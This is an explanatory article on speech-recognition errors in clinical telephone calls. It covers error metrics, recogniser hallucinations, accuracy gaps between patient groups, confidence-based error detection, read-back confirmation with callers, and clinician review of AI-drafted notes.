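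Known patient details are more powerful than a general list, but also riskier. In the prednisolone call, suppose the patient's record shows a dose of 15 milligrams. If that makes "fifteen" nine times as likely as "fifty", the products become 0.36 and 0.06, and the recogniser writes "fifteen" with a probability of 86 per cent. That is correct if the dose hasn't changed. If a hospital doctor raised it to 50 milligrams last week, the same damaged sound and record still produce "fifteen", and the transcript appears to confirm the old dose.

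It therefore makes sense to use the record to spell names and drugs, but not to let it influence the transcription of doses, negations or whether a symptom is present, because the clinic often relies on the call for those facts.

The last option is to have the recogniser supply several ranked alternatives and let a language model choose among them. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) compared this with letting the model rewrite the transcript freely, using short recordings in West Frisian, a minority language of the Netherlands. Qwen3 had a word error rate of 14.7 per cent when it had to choose one of five alternatives. When it could write its own version, the rate was 14.4 per cent without examples and at best 13.8 per cent with them. Restricting the model to the alternatives raised the error rate by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points.

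That drawback may be acceptable on a clinical call, because every alternative is at least a reasonable match to the sound, as scored by the recogniser. A corrector limited in this way could write "OxyContin" only if the word was already in the recogniser's list. But the right words may not be in the list, and a language model can still choose a wrong alternative because its wording is more usual. If the list contains both "fifteen" and "fifty" and nothing else in the call shows which is right, either choice is a guess, and the software should show both to whoever reads the transcript.

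## Which transcription errors change clinical meaning?

A transcription error changes clinical meaning when it drops a "no", alters a dose or a time, replaces a drug, or omits or invents a symptom. One wrong word can be enough, so a transcript with a low word error rate (WER) can still be dangerous. In a study by Ellis and colleagues, two eye doctors graded 298 faulty transcripts, and WER was only weakly related to their grades. Error rates that count only medical terms detect wrong drug names better, but they usually miss errors in negations and doses.

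In the invented examples below, each error affects one word in ten, so the WER is 10 per cent every time.

| What the caller said | Harmless error | Dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| Well, I have had no chest pain since the operation | "Well" is missing | "No" is missing |
| I take fifteen milligrams of it every morning with breakfast | "Every" becomes "each" | "Fifteen" becomes "fifty" |
| My eye is red, sticky, painful and sensitive to light | "My" becomes "the" | "Painful" is missing |
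| The doctor at the hospital put me on hydroxyzine yesterday | "At" becomes "in" | "Hydroxyzine" (for itching) becomes "hydralazine" (for blood pressure) |
| I have had some pain since I left the hospital | An extra "the" | An extra "chest" before "pain" |

Recognisers do make errors like these. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, added noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations in English and compared Whisper's transcripts of the clean and noisy versions. They give four examples of what changed:

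- A patient who could climb "3 or 4 flights of stairs" before feeling breathless could now manage only "three or four steps".
- Pain that had lasted two hours had now lasted two days.
- A patient who had not seen a circular rash, which can be a sign of Lyme disease, now had one.
- After a complaint about an aching ankle, the transcript added a question about blood in the stool and the words "I take Metformin", a diabetes drug.

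A language model then turned each transcript into a structured clinical note. Steady background noise raised the WER by only 0.71 points but nearly doubled the share of notes rated unsafe. Another language model, GPT-5.2, rated the notes by comparing each one with a list of facts that doctors had checked. Ratings by doctors would be stronger evidence, and none of the recordings came from a telephone.

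### How clinicians graded the errors

Ellis and colleagues took 123 patient utterances from 21 calls made by Ufonia's automated agent after cataract surgery, and 175 from 21 mock primary-care consultations. For each one, the two doctors read the patient's actual words, the transcript and a few preceding lines. They judged whether someone who had only the transcript would understand the patient's condition differently, and chose one of three grades:

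- **0:** no change in understanding
- **1:** a change with minimal clinical impact
- **2:** a change with significant clinical impact

In an example from the scoring instructions, a patient says the eye is "not painful, just a bit gritty" but the transcript reads "it's painful", an error that is scored as a 2.

The doctors gave the same grade 79 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because most of the errors were harmless and two people who usually answer "no change" will often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

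kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The doctors' reported kappa was 0.54, which means they achieved a little over half of the agreement possible beyond chance. This level is usually called moderate. Most of their disagreements were between grades 0 and 1. They then discussed the cases they had graded differently and settled on a final grade for each.

The team compared these grades with 28 automatic metrics, using the 278 utterances that still contained an error after they removed fillers such as "um". Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match), was 0.21 for WER and 0.23 for character error rate. The best metric, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, reached 0.42.

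Metrics can score a transcript with a clinically significant error above one with only harmless errors. In one example, a doctor asked a patient with breathing trouble about swollen lips and a closing throat, which can be signs of a life-threatening allergic reaction. The patient's answer began "Not throat", but the transcript had "not so". With one other small error in 17 words, the WER was only 12 per cent, but the doctors graded the impact as significant. Another patient, asked about nausea, said "been feeling fine actually", which became "it's sitting fine actually". The WER was 33 per cent, but the doctors graded the impact as harmless. All 28 metrics gave the first transcript the better score. The team chose this pair to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

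WER was still about 15 points higher on average for errors with significant impact than for harmless ones. The sampling made WER look less informative than it is, because the team left out every perfect transcript, all of which would have had a WER of zero and no clinical impact. The study shows that WER is poor at ranking utterances that already contain errors, but it doesn't show that a recogniser with a WER of 30 per cent is as safe as one with 5 per cent.

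The same selection explains the sample's average WER of about 50 per cent, which says nothing about typical calls.

### A language model as the judge

Ellis and colleagues also adapted a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to grade errors as the doctors had. They used 218 of the graded utterances to improve the model's instructions automatically and 30 to choose among versions of those instructions. The scoring penalised the model most heavily for calling a significant error harmless.

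On the remaining 50 utterances, the judge matched the agreed grades in 90 per cent of cases (95 per cent interval 82 to 96). The doctors' first grades matched the agreed ones in 94 and 80 per cent. The judge therefore did about as well as a doctor on this test, even though the doctors had set the agreed grades. But the published scores imply that only 11 to 13 of the 50 errors were significant, too few to establish how often the judge would miss a serious one.

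Six of the ten authors list an affiliation with Ufonia, which runs the calls and would benefit from a cheap way to show that they are safe. Both graders were eye specialists, although most of the utterances came from general practice. Gemini also had an advantage on the cataract calls, because it drafted the reference transcripts that people then corrected.

A clinic would also need to check whether the grading rules suit its own calls. The doctors' instructions class a wrong address as "no change", because it doesn't affect anyone's understanding of the patient's condition. On an ambulance call, a wrong address could be the worst error in the transcript. The judge's final instructions class a change from "once a day" to "twice a day" as minor. That rule would be dangerous for methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients normally take once a week and can die from taking daily.

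The judge is useful for choosing a recogniser, but it can't detect an error during a call because it needs a correct transcript for comparison.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SITAR*, offer a cheaper way of scoring consequences. They used language-model judgements to train a small model that always gives the same score to the same pair of texts. The method behind its training puts each error at one of three levels:

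- **0:** only the wording changes.
- **1:** the listener's understanding changes, but the intended outcome does not.
- **2:** the outcome changes.

A borderline error moves a third of a point towards the neighbouring level. The worst error sets the transcript's base score, and all the others together add less than a third of a point. One error that changes the outcome therefore scores higher than any number of harmless slips, which is the opposite of how WER works. Lu and colleagues developed the score for general speech, so clinicians would still have to test whether it detects a dangerous dose.

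### Error rates for medical terms

A simpler approach is to count errors only in medical words. *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues* (the test on synthetic German speech) does this in three steps:

1. Software lines up the transcript with the correct text, as it does for WER.
2. It compares the wrong words with a list of German names for diagnoses, procedures and drugs.
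3. It counts an error as medical if any word in it is spelled enough like one on the list.

Measuring errors in medical terms rather than in all words can change which recogniser looks better. Whisper's large model had a word error rate 7.5 points higher than the best system in the test, a Swiss product called recapp, while Whisper's medium model was 3.9 points higher. For medical terms, the large model was 3.5 points higher than recapp and the medium model 4.0, so the large model did slightly better than the medium one. In noise from crowded public spaces, the errors included "intravenous" changed to "intranasal" and "oxygen mask" changed to "oxygen mass".

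The list leaves out everyday phrases such as "no pulse", "short of breath" and "collapsed". The researchers defend this omission for software that fills in standard forms, but accept that a live triage system might need these phrases. A caller to an ambulance service is far more likely to say "he's not breathing" than to name a diagnosis.

*MedWER* (Behling, 2026) provides a fixed list of 19,373 English terms for drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury, and calculates WER only on the words and phrases in that list. It treats a multi-word name as one unit, so confusing "insulin glargine" with "insulin lispro" earns no credit for "insulin".

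Medical terms made up 2.7 per cent of the words doctors spoke in the mock primary-care consultations, so a recogniser could replace each with a wrong word and add less than three points to its overall WER. The table compares two recognisers on those consultations and on accented English recordings from EkaCare, the Indian scribe company. MedASR was trained on doctors' dictation.

| Recordings | Recogniser | Overall WER | WER on listed terms |
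|---|---|---|---|
| EkaCare | Whisper base | 23.0% | 30.8% |
| EkaCare | MedASR | 17.9% | 18.6% |
| Mock consultations | Whisper base | 19.1% | 23.4% |
| Mock consultations | MedASR | 42.8% | 24.5% |

On the mock consultations, MedASR was about as accurate as Whisper on medical terms but got more than twice as many words wrong overall. The extra errors were mainly in ordinary words, which include words that can change clinical meaning, such as "no", "not" and "stopped".

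If a patient says "I have no chest pain" and the transcript reads "I have chest pain", Behling's medical error rate is zero, because "no" isn't on the list. Transcribing "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty milligrams" normally scores zero too, since the list excludes numbers that stand alone. A longer list can solve only part of this problem. *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR* (2026), a study of Hausa, includes symptoms and clinical descriptions among its 66 terms. But it counts a term as correct if the word appears anywhere in the transcript, so "fever" would count as correct even if the transcript omitted the "no" before it.

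Drug names are even harder to recognise in accented speech. Afonja, Olatunji and colleagues (2024), in *Performant ASR Models for Medical Entities in Accented Speech*, tested 19 recognisers on clinical English read aloud in 93 African accents. Among those used without further training, Whisper's large model had the lowest WER, 37.3 per cent, but got only 42.5 per cent of medication terms exactly right. Microsoft's Azure got 61.1 per cent right despite a higher WER of 44.2 per cent, so a clinic choosing between the two by overall WER would pick the one that got more drug names wrong.

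Further training on accented speech, both clinical and general, raised the share of medication terms that Whisper's medium model transcribed correctly from 34.3 to 73.1 per cent. The test set contained only 276 medication terms, and software rather than people had identified them. Some of the errors were misspellings from which a reader could guess the drug, such as "quinidan" for the heart drug quinidine.

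### Text that nobody said

Hallucinated text is especially hard to notice because it can be fluent and plausible. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurement, made in spring 2023 by running 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's Whisper service. The speakers were people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a comparison group without it.

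Whisper invented text for 187 of the recordings, or 1.4 per cent. In 38 per cent of these, the invented text included something harmful, such as violence, a false claim about a person or a false source of authority. In one recording, the speaker said only that a firefighter or other rescuer might be coming, but Whisper added a sentence about "at least one worker who sustained critical shock".

The researchers looked for invented text by transcribing each recording twice and comparing the results. They would have missed any invention that came out the same both times, so the true rate may have been higher than 1.4 per cent. The recordings averaged ten seconds, so five minutes of a patient's speech is equivalent to about 30 recordings. If each had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of producing invented text, about a third of calls that long would contain some.

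Whisper's training probably explains why it adds text that nobody said. Its developers trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet without checking each transcript by hand. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) suggests that some of the silence, noise and music in that audio was paired with unrelated text, which taught the model to produce sentences when nobody was speaking. Koenecke and colleagues found several forms of phrases such as "Thank you for watching!", which appear to come from video subtitles.

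Later tests on audio without speech found much higher rates of invented text. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Whisper produced words in 40.3 per cent of 301,317 runs. In two-thirds of these cases, the same output also appeared in other runs, so much of the invented text consists of stock phrases. Whisper invented text more often on very short and very long clips.

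Other recognisers besides Whisper also write text when there is no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three newer ones, Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR, did this for 25 to 29 per cent of files that contained only noise, compared with 4.5 per cent for a model designed to recognise uncertain sound. Some developers train new recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that this can pass the fault on.

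These rates can't be applied directly to phone calls, because callers do speak and many products remove silent stretches before transcription.

### Does a telephone line cause more invented text?

Nobody seems to have counted hallucinated text in the same recordings before and after a telephone filter, so there is no direct evidence on whether the filter increases it. Silence may matter more than the missing frequencies. Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper invented text more often for people whose recordings had longer stretches without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) also lists long pauses and weak voices as risk factors in its summary of earlier work.

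If a clinic records the patient on a separate channel and sends the whole recording to the recogniser, the software has many chances to output words that nobody said, because the channel is silent while the other person talks. This would also happen on a wideband call recorded this way.

A very bad line may add to the risk. On the simulated 2G calls in Amharic, one recogniser's WER passed 132 per cent. Substitutions and deletions together can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have inserted at least 32 words for every 100 spoken. Some of these insertions may have been repetitions or split words, and the simulation included other faults besides the narrow band.

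The main contrary evidence is older. When Google's recogniser failed on the phone recordings of older people at home, it mostly left words out and rarely added any. An omission is also dangerous if it hides a symptom, but it doesn't attribute words to the patient that they never said.

### Which patients get more errors

If a recogniser works better for some patients than for others, dangerous errors won't be evenly distributed among them. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, compared recognisers on the speech of five Black and five White patients, who wore microphones on their clothes during home-care visits in New York. The table shows the median WER across their utterances.

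| Recogniser | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general | 33% | 50% |
| Amazon, medical | 37% | 54% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 72% | 75% |

The differences for both Amazon services were statistically significant, but the 860 utterances came from only ten people, so one or two patients who were hard to transcribe could account for much of the gap. The direction of the gap is still credible, because Zolnoori and colleagues cite an earlier study in which commercial recognisers made nearly twice as many errors for African American speakers as for White speakers.

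Amazon's medical transcription service got more medical names right than its general service, but did worse on the patients' speech as a whole. The researchers attribute this to training on the way health professionals talk. The sample contained only 21 medical names, so the evidence that the medical service handles them better is weak.

The general Amazon service had an average WER of 86 per cent on utterances of fewer than five words, compared with 37 per cent on those of more than eleven. It often transcribed the words correctly but assigned them to the wrong speaker. When an automated agent asks "Is your eye painful?", the patient may reply with one word, and if that word is wrong or missing in the transcript, the whole answer is lost.

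People with speech and language disorders also get worse transcripts. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, found that six commercial services had error rates 6 to 10 points higher for speakers with aphasia than for a comparison group. The difference remained when they matched the groups on age, education, background noise and other factors. They collected the transcripts in October 2023, so the gap may have changed since. They recommend reporting a rate of hallucinated text alongside WER, because an average can hide a few invented sentences.

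Low error rates on standard tests don't carry over to every accent. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) tested newer recognisers on African-accented English. Whisper large-v3 has a WER of 2.0 per cent on a standard collection of read English, but its WER was 31.8 per cent on simulated medical conversations in Nigeria and 24.7 per cent on real call-centre conversations. The best model, Intron-Sahara V2, had rates of 18.1 and 13.5 per cent. All the authors work for Intron Health, which makes Intron-Sahara V2, and the call-centre test covered only 16 calls, or 48 minutes of speech.

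A poor line could widen such gaps. Some speakers of African American English pronounce "th" as "d" or "t" and shorten groups of consonants. The telephone already weakens the "th" sound and some word endings, so a recogniser trained on little speech in this dialect would have even less sound information to identify words. It would then rely more on context, which it learned mainly from people who speak differently.

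The size of the effect depends on whether the line adds the same number of errors for everyone. If it added 3 points to each group's WER in the first row of the table, the rates would rise from 33 and 50 per cent to 36 and 53, and the gap would stay at 17 points. If it raised both rates by a fifth, they would reach about 40 and 60 per cent, and the gap would grow to 20 points. To find out which is closer, researchers would need to test the same patients' speech with and without the telephone line, which none of these studies did.

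## How can a bad transcript be caught before it is used?

Asking the caller is usually the best way to check a doubtful word, preferably with a question that doesn't require the software to recognise the same sound again. Software can help to decide when to ask, but no available warning sign is reliable enough to use alone. A clinician can review the transcript afterwards, but in a study of dictated notes, doctors left about half of the clinically significant errors that reached them in the notes they signed.

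A live call has no correct transcript to compare the automated one with, so a clinic cannot use WER or the language-model judge to check it. A clinic can still use both to audit past calls once a person has transcribed a sample.

*Read What You Hear* sorts the remaining methods into internal ones, which use the recogniser's own probabilities, and external ones, which add something, such as a second recogniser or a model trained to predict the error rate. *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics* (2025) warns that such predictions often depend on a particular recogniser or kind of speech, so a clinic would have to test them on its own calls.

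### Confidence scores

The probability that a recogniser gives to the word it chooses can serve as a confidence score. Software can then flag every word that scores below a threshold. The scores are easiest to use if they are calibrated, which means that about 80 per cent of the words with a confidence of 80 per cent are correct. To measure this, a scorer sorts the words into groups with similar confidence and calculates the expected calibration error (ECE):

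ECE = Σ (*n* ÷ *N*) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here *n* is the number of words in a group, *N* is the total number of words, and Σ means summing over the groups. If half the words have an average confidence of 95 per cent but only 85 per cent of them are correct, and the other half are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is 5 percentage points.

Calibration can be good on telephone speech. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, took a recogniser trained on audiobooks and tested it on phone conversations from Switchboard. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.08 points for the recogniser's own probabilities and 1.33 for a small extra network trained to predict its mistakes. It fell to 0.82 when that network also learned from untranscribed phone recordings and from the text of phone conversations.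 However, the team first adjusted all the scores using other, transcribed phone conversations, so a clinic would need some transcribed calls too.

Scores that are right on average can still miss many individual errors. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the best version missed about 15 per cent of the wrong words and wrongly flagged about 15 per cent of the right ones. For whole utterances, both rates were about 23 per cent.

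In the paper, confidence scores were somewhat worse at picking out fully correct utterances on phone calls than on clean audiobooks. Their error rate at the balanced threshold, which doesn't depend on the share of utterances that are correct, rose from 21.5 per cent on audiobooks to 28.4 per cent on calls. A summary score for the same task fell much further, from 91.68 to 52.31, but that score drops when there are fewer correct utterances to find. Errors appeared in 82.7 per cent of the phone utterances and 31.4 per cent of the audiobook ones, so random guessing would score about 17 on the calls and 69 on the audiobooks.

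Heavy noise is a more serious problem. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, added speech-like noise to 400 sentences and ran a medium-sized version of Whisper on them. Its confidence stayed fairly well calibrated until the noise was clearly louder than the speech. Beyond that point, 11.1 per cent of the word pieces it produced were wrong but had a confidence of at least 70 per cent. An added calibration step cut this to 6.6 per cent. The recordings were 16 kHz audio, not phone calls. The team also removed obvious hallucinations first, so the results are weak evidence about confidence in invented text.

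A recogniser's confidence score also reflects what people usually say. In the earlier invented example of a caller who took fifty milligrams of mirtazapine by mistake, a perfectly calibrated recogniser would write "fifteen" with a confidence of about 83 per cent, which few thresholds would flag. A word that the recogniser leaves out gets no score, although some newer detectors also estimate whether something is missing.

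### Disagreement between recognisers

A clinic can also run two recognisers on the same call and flag where their transcripts differ. *Pisets* (2026), a transcription system for lectures and interviews, compares Whisper with Wav2Vec2, a recogniser of a different design. It also compares Whisper's transcript of the original recording with its transcript of a stretched copy, a check that needs only one recogniser.

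Agreement between automatic transcripts can be a strong sign that they are right, but requiring it may leave most of the speech unapproved. In *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) accepted an utterance only if two versions of Whisper produced identical text and a language model flagged nothing in it as odd. The figures below are for children's conversation.

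| | Dutch | English |
|---|---|---|
| Utterances with an error, original Whisper | 52.6% | 32.0% |
| Utterances with an error, retrained Whisper | 24.7% | 42.8% |
| Utterances accepted | 40.5% | 21.0% |
| Accepted utterances with an error | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The method rejected 46 per cent of the correct Dutch utterances and 72 per cent of the correct English ones. Those rates may be acceptable for choosing recordings that need no checking, but callers would not tolerate an automated agent that queried four out of five answers. The language-model check is also poorly suited to catching the most dangerous errors, because a wrong transcript can still be a normal sentence, such as "I have chest pain" when the caller said "I have no chest pain".

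Two recognisers can make the same mistake. If the line has removed the final "n" of "fifteen", both may write "fifty". Recognisers also invent similar text. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people mark the words that nobody had said in transcripts of company earnings calls. All seven recognisers tested had thirteen invented words and phrases in common, including "okay", "thank you" and "yeah", and six invented "yes". They didn't necessarily invent the same word at the same moment. But an invented "yeah" after "Is your eye painful?" would be a harmful error, and a second recogniser might repeat it.

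Detectors built specifically for invented text are still weak. The best one in HALAS used internal values from Whisper large-v3. It found 58.5 per cent of the test utterances that contained invented text, and 53.9 per cent of its warnings were correct. Barański and colleagues deliberately chose difficult recordings. Invented text is rarer on ordinary calls, so a larger share of the warnings would probably be false.

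### Estimates of line quality

Software can estimate how bad a call sounds without comparing it to a clean copy. An older international standard, P.563, did this, according to *DNSMOS P.835* (2021). A newer estimator, NISQA, rates noisiness, coloration (an unnatural tone), discontinuity and loudness. Neither NISQA nor similar tools identify the specific cause of poor quality, according to *Impairments are Clustered in Latents of Deep Neural Network-based Speech Quality Models* (2025).

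These scores are moderately related to recognition errors. *Self-Supervised Speech Quality Assessment (S3QA)* (Ogg, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) tested this on clean English recordings damaged with filters, echo, noise and compression, including the GSM codec at 8 kHz. Whisper's word error rate correlated at −0.53 with NISQA, where a high score means good quality, and at 0.57 with the paper's own S3QA score, where a high score means more damage. The paper calculated error by comparing Whisper's transcripts of the damaged and clean copies, so it counted only errors caused by the damage. On real calls, errors due to dialect or unfamiliar drug names would probably weaken the relationship.

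A quality score is most useful at the start of a call, when an agent can ask the caller to turn off a speakerphone, move somewhere quieter or ring back before the clinical questions begin. It can't show which word is wrong.

### Counting missing syllables

Diaz-Asper and colleagues tried a simple way of finding omissions. Their software counted the syllables in the audio by looking for peaks in loudness where the voice was sounding. Other software counted the syllables in the machine transcript. The share missing is then

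missing share = 1 − (syllables in the transcript ÷ syllables counted in the audio)

The test used the phone calls with older people, where the average word error rate was 63 per cent, and the two groups of app recordings, where it was 45 and 17 per cent.

| | Telephone | App, patients | App, healthy speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllables in human transcripts | 453 | 58 | 81 |
| Syllables in machine transcripts | 251 | 51 | 80 |
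| Syllables counted in the audio | 597 | 64 | 76 |
| Average missing share | 57% | 16% | −7% |
| Correlation of missing share with WER | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Correlation of missing share with omissions | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.06 |

On the phone calls, the missing share predicted the error rate very well. A simple formula based on it estimated each recording's WER with a typical error of 5 to 12 points. For healthy speakers using the app, the missing share had no predictive value.

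The difference makes sense because omissions were common in the phone calls and varied greatly from call to call, but were rare in healthy speakers' transcripts. The method can't detect most substitutions, since "fifteen" and "fifty" both have two syllables, and "hydroxyzine" and "hydralazine" both have four. One missing "no" would also go undetected among the hundreds of syllables in a call.

The syllable counter needs adjusting for each kind of line. On the phone recordings, it counted about 32 per cent more syllables than the human transcripts contained, so even a perfect transcript would have appeared to be missing about 24 per cent of the syllables. Invented text could also hide omissions, because its syllables would offset the missing ones. The method therefore suits recognisers that output nothing for bad audio better than those that invent text.

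### How many errors would a detector catch?

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 utterances contain a harmful error, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. It flags 80 per cent of the utterances with a harmful error and leaves 90 per cent of the others unflagged.

| | Harmful error | No harmful error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
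| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detector catches 40 of the 50 harmful errors but also raises 95 false alarms, so **only 30 per cent of its warnings are correct**. If each call has 20 utterances, staff or callers would have to deal with nearly three warnings per call.

A stricter threshold might raise sensitivity to 90 per cent and lower specificity to 80 per cent. The detector would then catch 45 errors and raise 190 false alarms, or 19 extra false alarms for each extra error caught. If only 10 of the 1,000 utterances had harmful errors, the original settings would catch 8 and raise 99 false alarms. With a better recogniser, a larger share of a clinic's warnings could therefore be false, and staff might start to ignore them.

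### Asking the caller

A warning during the call is more useful than one afterwards, because the caller can still answer. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) describes a system that looks for doubtful passages while someone is speaking. It quotes the words on either side of a doubtful passage and asks the speaker to repeat what came between them. A language model then uses the answer to correct only that passage, so it can't damage the rest of the transcript.

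The method reduced word errors by up to a relative 24 per cent on distant-microphone recordings of meetings and dinner parties. When the detector was set so that 70 per cent of its warnings were correct, it found between 10 and 49 per cent of the wrong word pieces, depending on the collection. The method assumes that people repeat themselves in better acoustic conditions, but a phone caller's second attempt normally goes through the same handset and network, so the gain could be smaller.

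An agent shouldn't wait for a warning before checking the most important facts. It can read back every dose, drug, name and date, as hospitals have long told staff to do with spoken orders. People get doses wrong even when no speech recogniser is involved. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Improving the Safety of Telephone or Verbal Orders* (2006) describes a case in which someone heard a phone order for 15 milligrams of the painkiller Toradol as 50, and the patient received the higher dose. In another case, a patient took five 30-milligram tablets of phenobarbital and the doctor wrote down 530 milligrams.

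The evidence for read-back between professionals is encouraging. In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, laboratories at three organisations asked the recipients of 822 phone calls to repeat the results. Read-back corrected 29 errors, about one for every 28 calls. It took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes for each error corrected.

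A smaller study at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, described by the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, found errors in 9.1 per cent of 70 spoken orders that were not read back and in none of 75 that were. The orders were given in person on ward rounds. If the true error rate with read-back were 4 per cent, a sample of 75 orders would contain no errors about one time in twenty.

Neither study tested a machine reading back to a patient, which is harder in some ways. The agent's voice also crosses the telephone line, so a caller who said "fifteen" may hear "fifty" as "fifteen" and agree. NCC MERP's *Recommendations to Reduce Medication Errors Associated with Verbal Medication Orders and Prescriptions*, from a US council on medication safety, advises saying "fifty milligrams" and then "five zero milligrams". It also advises confirming a drug by spelling it, as in "S as in Sam", or by stating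 what it is for. Most patients would probably find the purpose easier to give, and it would distinguish hydroxyzine for itching from hydralazine for blood pressure.

The caller's reply can also be ambiguous or misrecognised. If an agent asks "You have no chest pain, is that right?", "no" could mean that the caller has chest pain or that they don't. Recognisers do badly on very short answers, as in the home-care recordings from New York. The agent could instead ask the caller to press 1 for chest pain and 2 for none.

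Keypad entry avoids speech recognition, so it works well for doses, dates of birth and phone numbers. Callers can still press the wrong key, so the agent should read keyed numbers back too. Some callers can't easily use a keypad because they have poor sight or unsteady hands, or are holding the phone to their ear.

Read-back covers only what is already in the transcript, so to find an omitted symptom the agent has to summarise the call and ask whether anything is missing. If the caller corrects the same fact twice, sounds distressed or mentions something urgent, the safest choice is to transfer the call to a person, who should hear the caller directly and treat the transcript as provisional. On an emergency call, even one round of clarification may take too long.

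### Reviewing the draft afterwards

The clearest figures on review come from dictation. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes from the recogniser's draft to the version the doctor signed. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's future care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit.

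| Version | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's draft | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After a professional transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

Transcriptionists removed 91 per cent of the significant errors, and the doctors' review then reduced the remaining 41 to 21. Those 41 were probably the hardest to spot, so doctors might remove a larger share of the errors in a raw draft. But the doctors were checking their own dictation, usually within about a day, and could remember what they had meant. A clinician reviewing an automated agent's call does not have that memory to rely on.

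*For the record* reviews software that drafts clinical notes from conversations. Its passage on clinicians' editing cites the fall from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent as evidence for human review. Most of that fall happened before the doctors saw the notes, so a clinic without transcriptionists shouldn't expect the same result.

Omissions are especially hard to notice because the reader has to realise that something is missing. In one note from Zhou's study, a doctor prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours "PRN", meaning only as needed. The recogniser left out "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. Two annotators employed to find errors in a subset of the notes each missed about 22 per cent of the errors that the other found.

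Time pressure makes careful reading less likely. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (Elsayed, 2026) warns that people check less carefully when automated notes usually look good enough. It recommends a minimum review that includes medications and important negatives such as "no chest pain".

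Reviewers need the audio to check these items, because a sentence with a wrong dose or a missing "no" can still make sense. Software can link each word to the point in the recording where it was spoken, so that checking a dose takes a few seconds. It can also highlight doubtful words, which *Pisets* recommends so that people can make quick corrections without reading the whole transcript. Relying on the highlights alone is risky on a clinical call. In the invented example, reviewers who looked only at highlighted utterances would miss 10 of the 50 harmful errors.

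A reviewer can replay a call only while the recording exists, but Elsayed also recommends limiting how long clinics keep raw audio. In Zhou's study, doctors took a median of about 23 hours to sign a note, but the average was four and a half days and the longest was 146 days. A clinic that deletes every recording after a few days may therefore delete some before anyone has checked the notes. Deleting each recording once its note has been reviewed would avoid this, but the clinic would also need a review deadline to limit how long it keeps the audio.

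A clinic has to audit some unflagged utterances to find out how many errors its checks miss. In the invented example, 865 unflagged utterances contain 10 harmful errors, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one. That audit could easily find none, even though the checks miss one in five harmful errors.

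## What does safe use in clinical care require?

Safe use requires a reliable way to catch dangerous errors before they affect a patient, and a test on the service's own calls to estimate how many errors it misses. Errors are easier to catch if a person also hears the caller. A clinician can check a draft note against their memory of the consultation, and an emergency call handler hears the caller while the software runs, but when an automated agent makes the call, there may be no human listener.

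| Use | What a wrong word can do | Who else hears the caller | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft note | Enter the record and mislead staff later | The clinician | Review before signing |
| Live support | Cause a false alert, or prevent a true one | The call handler | The handler still decides |
| Automated agent | Leave a patient without a needed review | Often nobody | Confirmation by the caller, and transfer to staff when in doubt |

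The table lists uses in order of how hard it is to catch errors, starting with the easiest. The possible harm also depends on the call. An agent that only books appointments can do less damage than an alert system for cardiac arrest.

### Draft notes

AI scribes, which draft notes from conversations, are spreading quickly in Britain. Of the 1,003 GPs surveyed in August 2025 for *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, 14 per cent used one and another 39 per cent intended to start soon. A year later, 27 products were in use across the NHS in England, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*.

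That article reports that Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, issued a warning on 31 August 2026. In one case, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the insulation around the nerves. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient received a diagnosis of nerve damage. Another scribe replaced a drug with one that had a similar name. A third recorded an instruction to continue Prozac, an antidepressant that the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

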